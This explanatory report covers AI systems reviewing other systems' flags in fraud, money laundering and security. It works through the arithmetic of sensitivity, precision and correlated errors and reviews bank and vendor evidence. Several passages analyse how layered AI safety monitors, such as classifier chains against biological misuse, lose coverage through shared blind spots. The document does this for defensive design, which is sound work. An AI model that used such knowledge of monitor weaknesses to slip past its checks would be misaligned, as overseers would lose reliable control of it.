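# When AI systems review other AI systems' flags: layered controls in fraud, money laundering, security and content moderation

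## What does it mean for one AI system to review another's flags?

Banks, corporate security teams and online platforms handle more payments, logins and posts than any staff could check, so they use software to mark suspicious items with a flag, also called an alert. A reviewer then either clears the flag (or dismisses or closes it), deciding that the item is harmless and needs no further action, or upholds or escalates it, confirming the suspicion so that action or a deeper investigation follows. People have traditionally made this decision, but increasingly a second AI system makes it or drafts it for a person to approve.

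The system that raises flags is the first layer, and the model or person that reviews them is the second. If the second layer sees only flagged items, the two form a flag-and-clear chain. The reviewer in such a chain can clear flagged items but cannot flag anything the first layer let through.

### One transfer, from detection to closure

Suppose a six-month-old trading company receives forty payments from strangers in a week and sends nearly all of the money abroad in one transfer. It may be a shell company passing on the proceeds of a scam, or it may sell phone cases online and have just paid its supplier.

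People set the threshold for this transfer long before it happened. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking supervisor, describes how banks sort customers into segments, such as small businesses or wealthy individuals, and set thresholds for each. A common method is to set the threshold a certain number of standard deviations from the average of past transactions. The monitoring software receives the customer's name, the amount, the date and the parties at both ends. It finds that the transfer crosses the threshold for small businesses and raises an alert.

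Rules of this kind mostly look at activity within a fixed period of a day, a week or a month, according to HKMA's *What are the benefits of artificial intelligence in monitoring suspicious activities?* (2024). The money has therefore often left before the alert appears. The bank still has to decide whether to report the company and whether to keep it as a customer.

At one Hong Kong bank that the HKMA reviewed, a machine-learning model then gives every alert an additional risk score. High-scoring alerts go to staff. The system closes low-scoring ones automatically, and staff check a sample of them. The bank also tracks the percentage of alerts that the system wrongly discounted. If the alert about the trading company scores low and falls outside the sample, no person looks at the transfer.

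If it scores high, an analyst opens the alert. In this first review, called alert triage, the analyst can dismiss the alert, keep the customer under watch or escalate to a full case. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) lists the analyst's evidence as the rule that triggered the alert, the transactions around it, the customer's file, the bank's policies and its notes on known laundering patterns, and earlier cases. If the file shows an online shop with a regular foreign supplier, the analyst would probably dismiss the alert.

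In the United States, an investigator who receives the case decides whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) lists two tasks at this stage: judging whether the case merits a report and documenting why if it does not. But in October 2025 FinCEN stated that institutions need not document a decision not to file, as Court (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of John Court*, speaking for the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group. The change saves work, and it may also leave less of a record for checking later whether the bank cleared the right cases.

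### Why a second layer exists

Harmful items are rare. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) describes a global bank that monitors over one billion transactions a month and filed over 137,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025, or roughly one report for every 88,000 transactions. The ratio does not measure crime, since one report can cover many transactions and undetected laundering goes unreported, but it gives an idea of how many transactions a bank must screen to find a few suspicious ones.

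When harmful items are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of a million transfers launder money. The base rate, which is the share of harmful items before any screening, is then one in 10,000. If a first layer flags 90 of the 100, its sensitivity, or recall, is 90%. The ten it passes are misses, and so is any harmful transfer that a reviewer later clears by mistake. If the first layer also flags 1% of the harmless transfers, it produces 9,999 false positives, or harmless items that carry a flag. The queue then holds 10,089 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred of them concerns a launderer. The share of flagged items that are harmful is the precision.

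Official figures for banks count only the alerts that become cases. FinCEN estimated that the original suspicious activity reports filed in 2019 came out of 5.56 million cases, each taking about 20 minutes to evaluate, according to Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020). It relied on a Bank Policy Institute paper's finding that banks file reports on 42% of the alerts they turn into cases. The other 58%, some 3.2 million cases, ended without a report. These cases had already been selected from a larger pool, so the false-positive rate among raw alerts is almost certainly higher. FinCEN could not tell how much higher because it lacked the information to estimate the cost of reviewing raw alerts, as Banking Exchange's *FinCEN underestimates time required to file suspicious activity report* noted. At 20 minutes each, the 10,089 alerts in the example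 above would take one person nearly two years to review.

The 42% covers cases in which a bank chose to file a report, and a report records only a suspicion. Court, whose group wants lighter reporting duties, argues that banks over-report because regulators penalise omissions. The incentive he describes is real, and it means that some of the "true" positives in banking statistics are harmless too. The number of reports keeps growing. Financial institutions filed about 2.75 million in 2019, according to FinCEN, and more than 4.1 million in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

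Figures for single alerts are firmer in security, because researchers can replay an attack whose course they know. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) ran four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through standard detection software. Of the 1,247 alerts in their sample, 1,022 (82%) were benign. A real security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks, would see a higher share of benign alerts, since most four-day stretches contain no such attack. Analysts there face tens of thousands of alerts a day, and a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises.

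The HKMA reported that many of the Hong Kong banks that have deployed AI in monitoring gave the large number of false positives as their main reason. False alerts take up staff time, and one regional bank told the HKMA that too many of them had also led to fatigue and raised the risk of missing an important signal. Tired reviewers also close alerts they should not. HKMA's *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026) lists "alert clearance without sufficient justification" among the points from a review of how banks handle wealthy clients. A fair test of an AI reviewer compares it with the overworked reviewers banks actually have, rather than with a careful expert who has unlimited time.

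### Three arrangements, and the error each one targets

In the most automated arrangement, an AI agent clears flags itself. A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that can search records and use tools before it decides. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested start from one alert, query the surrounding logs and then dismiss or escalate it. The Hong Kong bank's scoring model does the same job but only scores the alert, without gathering further evidence. Both are meant to reduce the first layer's false positives. But they can also add misses by dismissing alerts that were correct, and these mistakes can go unnoticed when a closed alert receives no further review.

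A more cautious bank has a person clear alerts with the help of an AI summary or recommendation. In the design that Torres and colleagues propose, a language model reviews the evidence about a money-laundering alert and returns a recommendation, a confidence level, a rationale that cites the evidence and a list of next steps. The analyst then decides. The design is again meant to help the analyst dismiss false positives faster, and also to prevent mistakes such as overlooking a record or closing an alert without giving reasons. The analyst is supposed to catch the model's errors, including invented amounts and dates, which Torres and colleagues treat as a known weakness of language models. The analyst can do this only to the extent that they resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

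AI can also review a flag after a platform has acted on it, when a user appeals a deleted post or a locked account. The aim is to find false positives that have already done harm. This arrangement is typical of online platforms, including Meta. Appeal review doesn't catch violations that were missed, because a scammer whose advertisement stayed up has no reason to appeal.

All of these depend on the second layer making mistakes on different items from the first. Suppose two layers each wrongly mark one harmless customer in ten as suspicious. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will mark about one harmless customer in a hundred. If the reviewer learned what counts as suspicious from the detector's past output, the figure could be close to one in ten, and the review would remove almost none of the false flags. Correlated errors are errors that two layers make on the same items more often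 than chance would produce. A shared blind spot is a kind of case that both layers tend to get wrong for the same reason, such as businesses whose customers pay in many small sums.

### What the first layer is made of

How much a reviewer can add depends heavily on what raised the flag. The oldest first layers are fixed rules, such as flagging any transfer above a set amount or any login from a particular country. Rules are easy to read and slow to change, and they ignore most of the context. Security teams tune them for broad coverage, which produces what Tsegai and colleagues call benign triggers, where the rule correctly matches its pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. In their sample, three rules produced 981 of the 1,022 benign alerts. These rules fired on successful mail-server logins, generic intrusion-detection events and the opening of encrypted connections.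 A second layer can easily filter out many alerts of this kind by looking up a little local context.

Trained classifiers learn from past examples and give each item a score. Banks usually train them on customer profiles, transactions, and previous alerts with the results of their review, according to the HKMA. The global bank with a billion monthly transactions replaced its rules with such a model, which it built with a cloud provider. The HKMA credits the change with 60% fewer false positives and two to four times as much suspicious activity detected. These look like the bank's own results, relayed by a supervisor that is promoting adoption, with no explanation of how they were measured. Improvement is still plausible. A better first layer can find harmful items that the rules missed, which no reviewer of the old alerts could have done. At another bank in the same report, a machine-learning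 model rated a group of customers high-risk when the rules had rated them medium, and the bank escalated 70% of them for investigation.

A good classifier's flags are harder to review. Its remaining false positives are cases that still looked suspicious after the customer's history was taken into account, so a second layer that reads the same history can add less. If both layers learned from the same past case decisions, they may also have learned the same mistakes.

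Language models can also serve as first layers, especially where the items are text, such as posts and messages. Banks have so far used them differently. In the HKMA's case studies, generative AI summarises and explains signals that other models raised, and adds outside research. Banking has the least evidence on language models that review other language models' flags, though many people would picture this pairing when they hear "AI checking AI". Much of the published evidence, including Tsegai and colleagues' work on security alerts, concerns flags raised by rules. A reviewer that does well on those flags has been shown to correct the errors of a crude detector, but it may do worse with flags from a sophisticated one.

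### How far banks have gone

Hong Kong offers an unusually clear view of how banks use AI in monitoring because its supervisor, the HKMA, told banks with significant operations there to study whether AI could improve it. The HKMA made the request in September 2024, and 48 banks did the study. By November 2025 their uses centred on detecting risk and ranking alerts by priority, according to HSF Kramer's *FinTech roundup 21 Nov 2025* (2025). Over 30% had already adopted AI for monitoring, and the HKMA expected the share to pass 80% within 12 to 24 months. Both percentages come from Timothy Loh LLP's *Supporting Artificial Intelligence Adoption in AML/CFT* (2025), a law firm's AI-assisted summary of the HKMA circular, so they deserve a little less trust than the circular itself.

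"Adopted AI" can mean many things, so the adoption chart in the HKMA's June 2026 report divides the monitoring workflow into risk detection, alert triage and investigation. Detection belongs to the first layer. AI reviews flags during triage and investigation, and banks now include both among their current or planned uses. The chart covers adoption of each by 2025, 2026 and 2027, so some of the adoption it shows is planned.

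Banks have mostly limited what they let AI do. A majority of Hong Kong banks reported active use of AI in risk or compliance, but only a few said it supported decisions as well as making the workflow more efficient. Fewer still run autonomous agents in core detection. The typical system summarises a case, sorts alerts or drafts a narrative. The regional bank that complained of alert fatigue already uses machine learning to prioritise its alerts, but its agent for writing investigation reports was still planned.

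However, AI applications now sometimes make decisions rather than only helping people make them, according to Raymond Chan, who heads the HKMA's anti-money-laundering work. He also said that the HKMA would never accept a bank's excuse that the machine had caused a problem (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026). In *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (June 2026), Chan announced a workshop for banks on agentic AI. According to the HKMA, more than half of financial institutions report using AI in their risk functions, but fewer than a third have a fully integrated framework for governing the models.

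## What does a second layer add, and what can it not recover?

A second layer removes false alarms, but it also clears some correct flags. A short calculation gives the size of both effects, which depend on how often the two layers make the same mistakes.

### The chain's sensitivity

A flag-and-clear chain catches a harmful item only if the first layer flags it and the second layer then upholds the flag. The chain's sensitivity is therefore a product of two probabilities, in which the vertical bar means "given":

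P(caught | harmful) = P(flagged | harmful) × P(upheld | flagged and harmful)

The chain can never be more sensitive than its first layer, because the second layer reviews only what the first one flags. If the first layer flags 80% of illicit payments, a perfect reviewer would keep the chain at 80%, but a real reviewer will wrongly clear some of those payments and lower it. The same limit applies in medicine when doctors give a second test only to patients who tested positive on the first. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) points out that a patient with a false negative on the first test never gets the second, however good the second may be.

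The losses grow with every stage. *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a face detector built from 32 classifiers in a row, each of which could permanently reject a patch of an image. Viola and Jones calculated that if each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces, the ten together keep only about 90%. False positives shrink much faster. If each of the ten stages lets through 30% of the patches without a face, only about six in a million survive. This trade-off is attractive when harmless items vastly outnumber harmful ones.

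The second factor in the formula covers only harmful items that the first layer flagged. Viola and Jones accordingly measured each stage on the examples that reached it. A bank can get the wrong answer if it uses a reviewer's sensitivity from a general test as the second factor.

OpenAI uses a chain of this kind to guard against biological misuse. Its system card for ChatGPT Agent (2025), a safety report on the product, describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that decides which of them are dangerous. The classifier recognised 96.0% of biology content in data that resembled ordinary traffic. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately hard examples. The product of these two rates, about 80%, means little because the tests used different material and measured different things. In the card for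 GPT-5.6 (2026), OpenAI instead reported recall for the whole chain, which includes the losses at both stages. On one difficult test set per subject, recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity.

### A million payments

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are illicit. The first layer flags 800 of the illicit payments and 2% of the innocent ones (19,980). The second layer upholds 95% of the flags on illicit payments and clears 90% of the flags on innocent ones.

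| | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit payments caught | 800 | 760 |
| Illicit payments missed | 200 | 240 |
| Innocent payments under suspicion | 19,980 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 3.8% | 27.6% |

These rates are realistic. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), a case study of a bank whose model closes the lowest-scoring alerts, cites an estimate that over 90% of alerts across the sector are false positives. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes a reviewing model that removed 80% of the false positives from a real bank's alerts and kept over 90% of the true positives. The reviewer in the example performs somewhat better than that model.

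The review would cut the number of alerts staff open for each crime they find from 26 to fewer than four. It would also dismiss 40 crimes that the bank had already flagged.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many of the 20,780 alerts staff could otherwise examine carefully. If they could examine all of them, the bank would miss up to 40 cases by using the AI reviewer. But if they have time for only 3,000 and pick them at random, they will see about 115 of the illicit payments. If they instead work through the 2,758 alerts that the AI upheld, they will see 760. The second layer can't raise the chain's sensitivity above the first layer's, but when staff time is short, it can greatly increase the number of crimes the bank acts on.

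The example also shows how performance figures can mislead. The second layer closed 18,022 alerts, and 17,982 of them were for innocent payments, so 99.8% of its closures were correct. Yet it dismissed 5% of the crimes it reviewed. Its closures look so accurate because crimes are rare even among the alerts. A reviewer that closed every alert unread would be right 96.2% of the time and catch no crimes. The reviewer in the example is right only 90.2% of the time, because it upholds alerts on nearly 2,000 innocent payments.

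The same rarity limits spot checks. An employee who checks 500 closed alerts at random should expect to find about one of the 40 lost crimes, and will find none about a third of the time. A bank most needs a vendor to tell it the share of flagged crimes that the reviewer upheld, but in practice this is much harder to estimate than the share of closures that were correct.

No later step in the chain recovers the 40 payments. A launderer may send more money and trigger a new alert. If the chain had an independent 76% chance of catching each payment, it would have a nearly 99% chance of catching at least one of three. That estimate is too optimistic, because a reviewer that accepted an innocent explanation for one payment will probably accept it for the next.

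### When both layers suspect the same people

So far the example has simply assumed that the reviewer clears 90% of the innocent flags. In practice this rate depends on how far the two layers share their mistakes. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of innocent payments that each layer would wrongly suspect if it examined all of them, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. Then:

P(both err) = ab + r·√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b))

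The term ab is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The rest is the extra overlap from shared blind spots, and it is zero when r is zero.

Suppose that each layer wrongly flags 2% of innocent payments. If their errors are independent, both flag about 400 of the 999,000 innocent payments, and the reviewer clears 98% of the first layer's false alarms. If the correlation r between their errors is 0.5, both flag about 10,200, and the reviewer clears only 49%. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference between the two cases, since each layer has a 2% error rate in both.

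Small correlations matter too. When the two error rates are equal and low, r is close to the share of the first layer's false alarms that the second repeats. A reviewer with a 2% error rate and an r of about 0.08 would clear 90% of false alarms, as in the payment example. That leaves five times as many innocent customers under suspicion as there would be if the two layers' errors were independent.

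This is why a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary items does not predict its accuracy on flagged ones. Most innocent payments are wages, rent and groceries, which any competent model clears. The innocent payments that get flagged are the ones that already look like crimes. At an r of 0.5, the same reviewer misclassifies 2% of innocent payments in general and 51% of the innocent payments that reach it. Viola and Jones found the same effect among their face classifiers. Patches that one stage had mistaken for faces were harder to classify than typical patches, so later stages had higher false-positive rates for the same detection rate. They dealt with this by training each later stage on the false positives of earlier stages.

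For harmful items the bias is in the opposite direction. The crimes in the queue already looked suspicious to the first layer, so a similar reviewer will find most of them suspicious too. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states the general rule that when two tests are positively dependent, the second becomes more sensitive among people who were positive on the first and less sensitive among those who were negative. The reviewer that upholds 95% of flagged crimes might catch only 80% of all crimes. In that case it would catch only a fifth of the 200 that the first layer missed, and a bank that relied on the 95% would overestimate how well it could screen unflagged payments.

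Medical data show how strongly errors can overlap. Fanshawe and colleagues examined 1,309 patients in Oxford who had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, the first test was wrongly positive for 129, and the second was also wrongly positive for 63 of these. Independent errors would have produced about 11. The correlation between the two results was 0.479 for patients without cancer and 0.667 for patients with it, though the second figure rests on only ten cases. The first test missed one of the ten cancers, and the repeat missed it too. Running one test twice is close to the worst case for shared errors, so two different AI models may do better, but how much better has to be measured.

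According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, the medical literature commonly assumes that tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on each other. A bank that buys a detector from one vendor and a reviewer from another probably has the same problem. Each vendor can state its own product's error rate, but neither can state how often both products make the same errors without running them on the same payments.

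A low r isn't always reassuring either. If the two error rates differ, r can't reach 1, because the overlap can't exceed the smaller rate. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* includes a limit of this kind in its model. Suppose the first layer wrongly suspects 2% of innocent payments and the reviewer 10%. Even if the reviewer repeats all of the first layer's mistakes, r is only 0.43. The share of false alarms that the reviewer repeats is easier to interpret.

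### "Both must agree" and "either can stop"

In a flag-and-clear chain, both layers must agree before the bank acts against a payment. In other systems, either layer can stop an item on its own. For example, an AI company may train its model to refuse dangerous requests and also run a separate monitor that blocks dangerous answers, so an attacker has to get past both.

Economists studied these two designs long before AI systems used them. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared a hierarchy, in which two bureaus must both accept a project, with what they called a polyarchy, in which either of two firms can accept it. If each screener independently accepts a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p), which is higher unless p is zero or one. The polyarchy therefore accepts more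 good projects and also more bad ones. Which design is better depends on which error does more harm and on how common good projects are.

Correlation between the layers' errors affects the designs in opposite ways. The table assumes two layers that would each catch 80% of the 1,000 illicit payments alone and wrongly suspect 2% of the innocent ones. It compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.5. This correlation is the same for illicit and innocent payments in the table, but in reality the two correlations can differ, as they did in the Oxford data.

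| Design | r | Illicit payments caught | Innocent payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 0 | 640 | 400 |
| Both must agree | 0.5 | 720 | 10,200 |
| Either can stop | 0 | 960 | 39,600 |
| Either can stop | 0.5 | 880 | 29,800 |

When either layer can stop a payment, a crime gets through only if both layers miss it. If each layer misses 20% of crimes and their misses are independent, both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If their misses are correlated at an r of 0.5, both miss 12%. The shared blind spots therefore halve the improvement the bank gets from adding the second layer, from 16 percentage points to 8.

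Where both layers must agree, the same correlation raises the share of crimes caught from 64% to 72%. The reviewer upholds 90% of the flagged crimes instead of 80% because its judgements are closer to the first layer's, not because it is better at recognising crimes. It also upholds flags on 25 times as many innocent payments. A reviewer that agreed with every flag would lose none of the flagged crimes, but it would be useless because it would clear none of the flagged innocent payments.

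Correlated errors thus mainly leave innocent people under suspicion in a flag-and-clear chain, whereas in an either-can-stop design they mainly let harmful items through. In both designs, they reduce the improvement the second layer was meant to provide. It is hard to judge the damage from two models' shared errors without knowing how the system combines their decisions and whether the errors concern harmful or harmless items.

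OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that the loss from shared errors can be large in an either-can-stop design. On the cybersecurity test set, recall was 74.9% for users' prompts, 79.8% for the model's answers and 80.6% overall. If both checks covered the same cases, and the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check caught it, then the check on prompts added less than one percentage point to the check on answers. Independent checks would have reached about 95% overall. For biology, the overall figure was 94.8%, against nearly 99% under independence. One would expect considerable overlap, because the same monitoring system checks both the prompts and the answers in a conversation. OpenAI evidently regards shared errors as a problem, since it writes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) that it trains the model to refuse biological misuse separately from training its classifiers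 "to decorrelate our safeguards".

Banks mostly choose the design in which both layers must agree to stop a payment because crime is rare. With independent layers, the either-can-stop design in the table catches 320 more crimes but stops about 39,200 more innocent payments, or 122 for every additional crime caught. Few banks could impose that on their customers. The either-can-stop design is easier to justify if one missed item could kill many people, as with instructions for a biological weapon, or if a wrong stop causes only a short delay.

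### Loosening the first layer

A bank that trusts its reviewer can lower the threshold of its first layer, making it more sensitive, and rely on the reviewer to remove the extra false alarms. This is the one way a second layer can indirectly help catch more crime, and it is standard practice in other fields. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on tests for neglected tropical diseases, says that a highly sensitive test usually comes first and a highly specific one second. Viola and Jones loosened their first classifier until it kept every face in their validation set, which meant it also passed 40% of everything else. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI set the threshold of its first classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content and accepted lower precision in return.

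In the payment example, suppose the bank lowers the threshold until the first layer catches 900 crimes and flags 5% of innocent payments. The queue grows from 20,780 to 50,850 alerts. If the reviewer's rates stay the same, the two layers together catch 855 crimes instead of 760, which is more than the first layer flagged on its own at the original threshold. Staff receive 5,850 upheld alerts instead of 2,758, and precision falls to 14.6%.

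The reviewer's rates probably won't stay the same, though. The 100 additional crimes looked innocent at the old threshold, and they may look innocent to the reviewer too. If it upholds only half of them, the chain catches 810 crimes. The additional false alarms may also look more innocent, which would make them easier to clear and improve precision. But if staff still have time for only 2,758 alerts, the bank must also make the reviewer stricter, and a stricter reviewer wrongly clears more crimes. If it upholds fewer than 84.4% of the flagged crimes, the chain will catch fewer than the 760 it caught before the change, despite the more sensitive detector.

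Loosening a layer is more dangerous in an either-can-stop design, where it means letting more items pass. A team might relax a strict first layer because customers complain about blocked payments and there is now a second layer. Suppose the first layer's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60% while the second layer's stays at 80%. If their errors are independent, the two layers still catch 92% of crimes between them. If their errors have a correlation (r) of 0.5, they catch 82%, hardly more than the 80% that the first layer used to catch alone.

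## Can an AI agent safely close money-laundering alerts?

An AI agent can already do most of a first review by collecting and comparing the records, recommending a decision and writing down the reason. The published results mostly measure how many alerts such systems spare analysts from reviewing, or how often they agree with analysts' past decisions. Neither measures how many alerts about real crimes they close by mistake.

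### What the reviewer has to decide

Banks produce two main kinds of financial-crime alert. Transaction monitoring flags payments that look unusual, like the trading company's transfer abroad. Name screening checks customers and the parties to payments against sanctions lists, which name the people and companies a bank must not deal with. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) explains why name screening produces so many alerts, almost all of them false positives. A bank searches for thousands of listed people among hundreds of thousands of customers, and many of the names are common, have several spellings in the Latin alphabet or come with aliases.

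The first-level analyst who reviews a name alert checks whether the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the list, and whether the name is different or only spelled differently. One reliable record can often settle the alert. A transaction-monitoring alert is harder because the analyst has to judge the purpose of a payment. An invoice from a phone-case factory may explain the trading company's transfer, but a launderer can forge an invoice.

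An LLM agent takes over the analyst's steps. *Agentic AI for AML Investigations*, a case study by Hawk, which sells such an agent, describes them. The agent reads the alert and gathers information about the customer. It assesses where the money came from and whether the activity fits the customer's profile, then looks into the other parties to the payments. It also traces money between accounts and looks for patterns such as circular transfers or customers who share an address. Finally, it recommends closing or escalating the alert and documents its work.

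### What the Hong Kong figures count

The HKMA's June 2026 report describes a global bank whose new risk model, Dynamic Risk Assessment, produced 60% fewer false positives and found two to four times as much suspicious activity. The report doesn't name the bank, but it is almost certainly HSBC, because HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* gives the same figures for a system with the same name. HSBC developed that system with Google and piloted it in 2021.

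Google Cloud (2023) published these figures more than three years ago, when it launched the product. It explained that "two to four times" refers to the number of suspicious activity reports HSBC filed, compared with a similar period under the old rules. Google Cloud reported a 60% fall in all alerts, whereas HSBC and the HKMA apply the figure to false positives.

Both versions could be roughly right. Google Cloud cites an estimate that about 98% of alerts from older systems never lead to a report. If HSBC's rules were typical, 1,000 alerts would have led to 20 reports. The new system would raise about 400 alerts and lead to 40 to 80 reports. Alerts without a report would fall from 980 to between 320 and 360, and the share of alerts that lead to a report would rise from 2% to between 10% and 20%. An HSBC manager has since told a conference that the bank was finding more than twice as many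 reportable cases as under its rules, which is at the lower end of the range (O'Donogue, 2025, *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*).

That is a large improvement, but the total can rise even if the new model drops cases that the old rules caught. If the rules led to 100 reports and the model leads to 250, the 250 may include all of the original 100 or only 70 of them. Katkov (2023) writes in *HSBC*, a profile for the research firm Celent, that HSBC tests in each country whether the model outperforms the old system before the model goes live. He reports fewer alerts and a higher share that lead to reports, but doesn't count the correct alerts that only the old system raised. The case is also weak evidence about closing alerts, because HSBC's model raises alerts that analysts still review.

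The HKMA's second case, a regional bank, comes closer to a chain of AI reviewers. The bank kept its existing transaction-monitoring system and added a model that ranks the alerts by priority. It layered another model on top that gives every customer a continually updated risk score between 0 and 1, based on the customer's overall activity and links to other people and companies. The bank says it built the customer model mainly to detect more crime, while other banks use such scores to do fewer periodic reviews.

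Scoring customers as well as alerts could help the bank find launderers whose payments never crossed a threshold. Missing these launderers is the main limit of a flag-and-clear chain. But the models all depend on the bank's transaction records, so a badly recorded payment could cause errors in all of them.

The HKMA reports fewer false positives at the regional bank but doesn't say how many fewer, and it gives no rate of wrongly closed alerts for either bank. It also doesn't explain what happens to the regional bank's lowest-ranked alerts. Ranking leaves these alerts open, but if staff never review them, any laundering they flag goes uninvestigated, just as it would if the alerts were closed.

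### A test on artificial alerts

Researchers can measure missed crimes more directly if they simulate the crimes themselves. Torres and colleagues tested their triage design this way in April 2026. Their main dataset contains over 16 million artificial transactions and 20,000 alerts, which its creators generated from a statistical model of a real bank's confidential data. Torres and colleagues also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among ordinary payments. Where the data had dates, they trained on the earliest 70% of alerts and tested on the latest 20%.

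The design has two safeguards against a persuasive but wrong explanation. The first is evidence retrieval. For each alert, the system collects a small set of policy documents, customer records, transactions and similar past cases, and gives each item an identifier. The language model must cite these identifiers and list any evidence that is missing or contradicts its conclusion. The system then automatically checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates match, and sends the draft back if they don't.

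The other safeguard is a set of counterfactual checks, which test whether the model's stated reason affects its decision. If the model cites a payment to a high-risk company as its reason for recommending escalation, the system can remove the link to that company and run the case again. The recommendation should change, or at least become weaker. If the model gives the same answer for the same reason, its explanation didn't reflect how it reached the decision.

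Torres and colleagues scored each system on the alerts it escalated. Their full design reached an F1 score of 0.62. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The table shows their results as the number of alerts per 100 suspicious ones.

| System | Suspicious alerts escalated (of 100) | Harmless alerts also escalated | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 78 | 355 | 0.29 |
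| Language model alone | 60 | 134 | 0.41 |
| Classifier using summary data on each alert | 66 | 91 | 0.51 |
| Classifier using the network of transactions | 71 | 83 | 0.56 |
| Language model with evidence retrieval | 73 | 76 | 0.59 |
| Language model with retrieval and counterfactual checks | 75 | 67 | 0.62 |

The full design escalated nearly as many suspicious alerts as the simple rules did, but only about a fifth as many harmless ones. Most of its advantage over the language model alone came from evidence retrieval. The counterfactual checks added only 0.03 to the F1 score, though they made the explanations more reliable.

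However, it failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts. It may have kept some of these under watch rather than dismissing them, but Torres and colleagues don't report the two outcomes separately. A bank that let this system close alerts on its own could miss up to a quarter of the crimes its first layer had found.

Good documentation doesn't solve this problem. In the full design, 98% of citations pointed to real evidence, compared with 62% for the language model alone, and the rate of wrong amounts, dates and similar errors fell from 11% to 3%. An auditor who checked only whether the cited records existed would approve nearly all the files, probably including many for suspicious alerts that the system closed.

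The error rates could be quite different at a real bank. Torres and colleagues warn that artificial data may not reflect poor record-keeping, changes in customers' behaviour or activity that spans several products. They also had to create the policy documents and past case summaries that the model retrieved, and real case notes are probably less tidy. The data's labels were close to "suspicious" and "not suspicious", so the researchers had to decide which alerts belonged in the "monitor" category. The study also didn't include launderers who adapted to the reviewer. Torres and colleagues don't name the language models they used, and a stronger one might do better.

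They recommend that a bank next run the system in shadow mode on its own past alerts, recording the decisions without acting on them, and then still require a person's approval. They also suggest cutting costs by having a simpler model score all alerts first and sending only the riskiest or most ambiguous ones through the full process. But the extra safeguards would then not be applied to a crime that the simpler model had scored as low-risk.

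Public tests of name screening are even newer. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, from November 2026, describes itself as the first public test of whether models that a bank can run on its own computers can clear such alerts safely. The researchers combined public sanctions lists with invented customers, including a group with Turkish names. They compared the models with simple rules and reported the misses and the work left for the next level of review. They registered their plan in advance, but an error in how they built the test reversed their conclusion about safety. They described the error alongside the registered result. Vendors seldom publish enough about their tests for anyone else to find an error like this.

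### Agreement with past analysts

Hawk's case study has the advantage of using real alerts. Alviere, a financial company and Hawk customer, ran the agent on three months of past alerts from four lines of business and compared the results with its analysts' decisions. According to Hawk, the agent escalated every alert that the analysts had confirmed as a true positive and recommended closing 98% of those they had dismissed as false positives.

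These figures measure agreement with the analysts, so any mistake the analysts made counts as a correct answer. Suppose they reviewed 1,000 alerts, of which 50 concerned crimes. They escalated 40 of the crimes and closed everything else, which is 960 alerts, including the other ten crimes. Now imagine two agents that both escalate the 40 and close 941 of the 960:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
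| Confirmed true positives escalated | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Agreement on closed alerts | 98% | 98% |
| Crimes among the 19 extra alerts it escalates | 0 | 10 |
| Actual sensitivity | 80% | 100% |

Both agents would get the same score as Hawk's, although agent A repeats all of the analysts' misses and agent B repeats none. Even if agent B made no false escalations, it would still disagree with the analysts on ten closures, and the comparison would count those as errors.

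Hawk says the agent caught 13 risks that the analysts had missed, which suggests that the analysts made mistakes. In one case, a transfer 400 times larger than usual led the agent to an account that collected money from many sources and quickly sent it abroad. In another, a $500 transfer led to a larger network that moved cash to Mexico. These are plausible examples of what an agent can add, because a hurried analyst may look only at the account in the alert. But Hawk doesn't say who confirmed the 13 risks or whether Alviere reported any of them to the authorities. And if the analysts missed these risks, they may have missed others that the agent also overlooked.

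The agent is likely to make some of the same mistakes as the bank's analysts, because Hawk configured it to follow Alviere's existing policies and procedures. This makes its decisions easier to defend and more consistent with the rest of the bank's work. But if the procedures call for analysts to accept a weak explanation, the agent will probably accept it too. A model trained on the analysts' decisions would similarly reproduce their mistakes.

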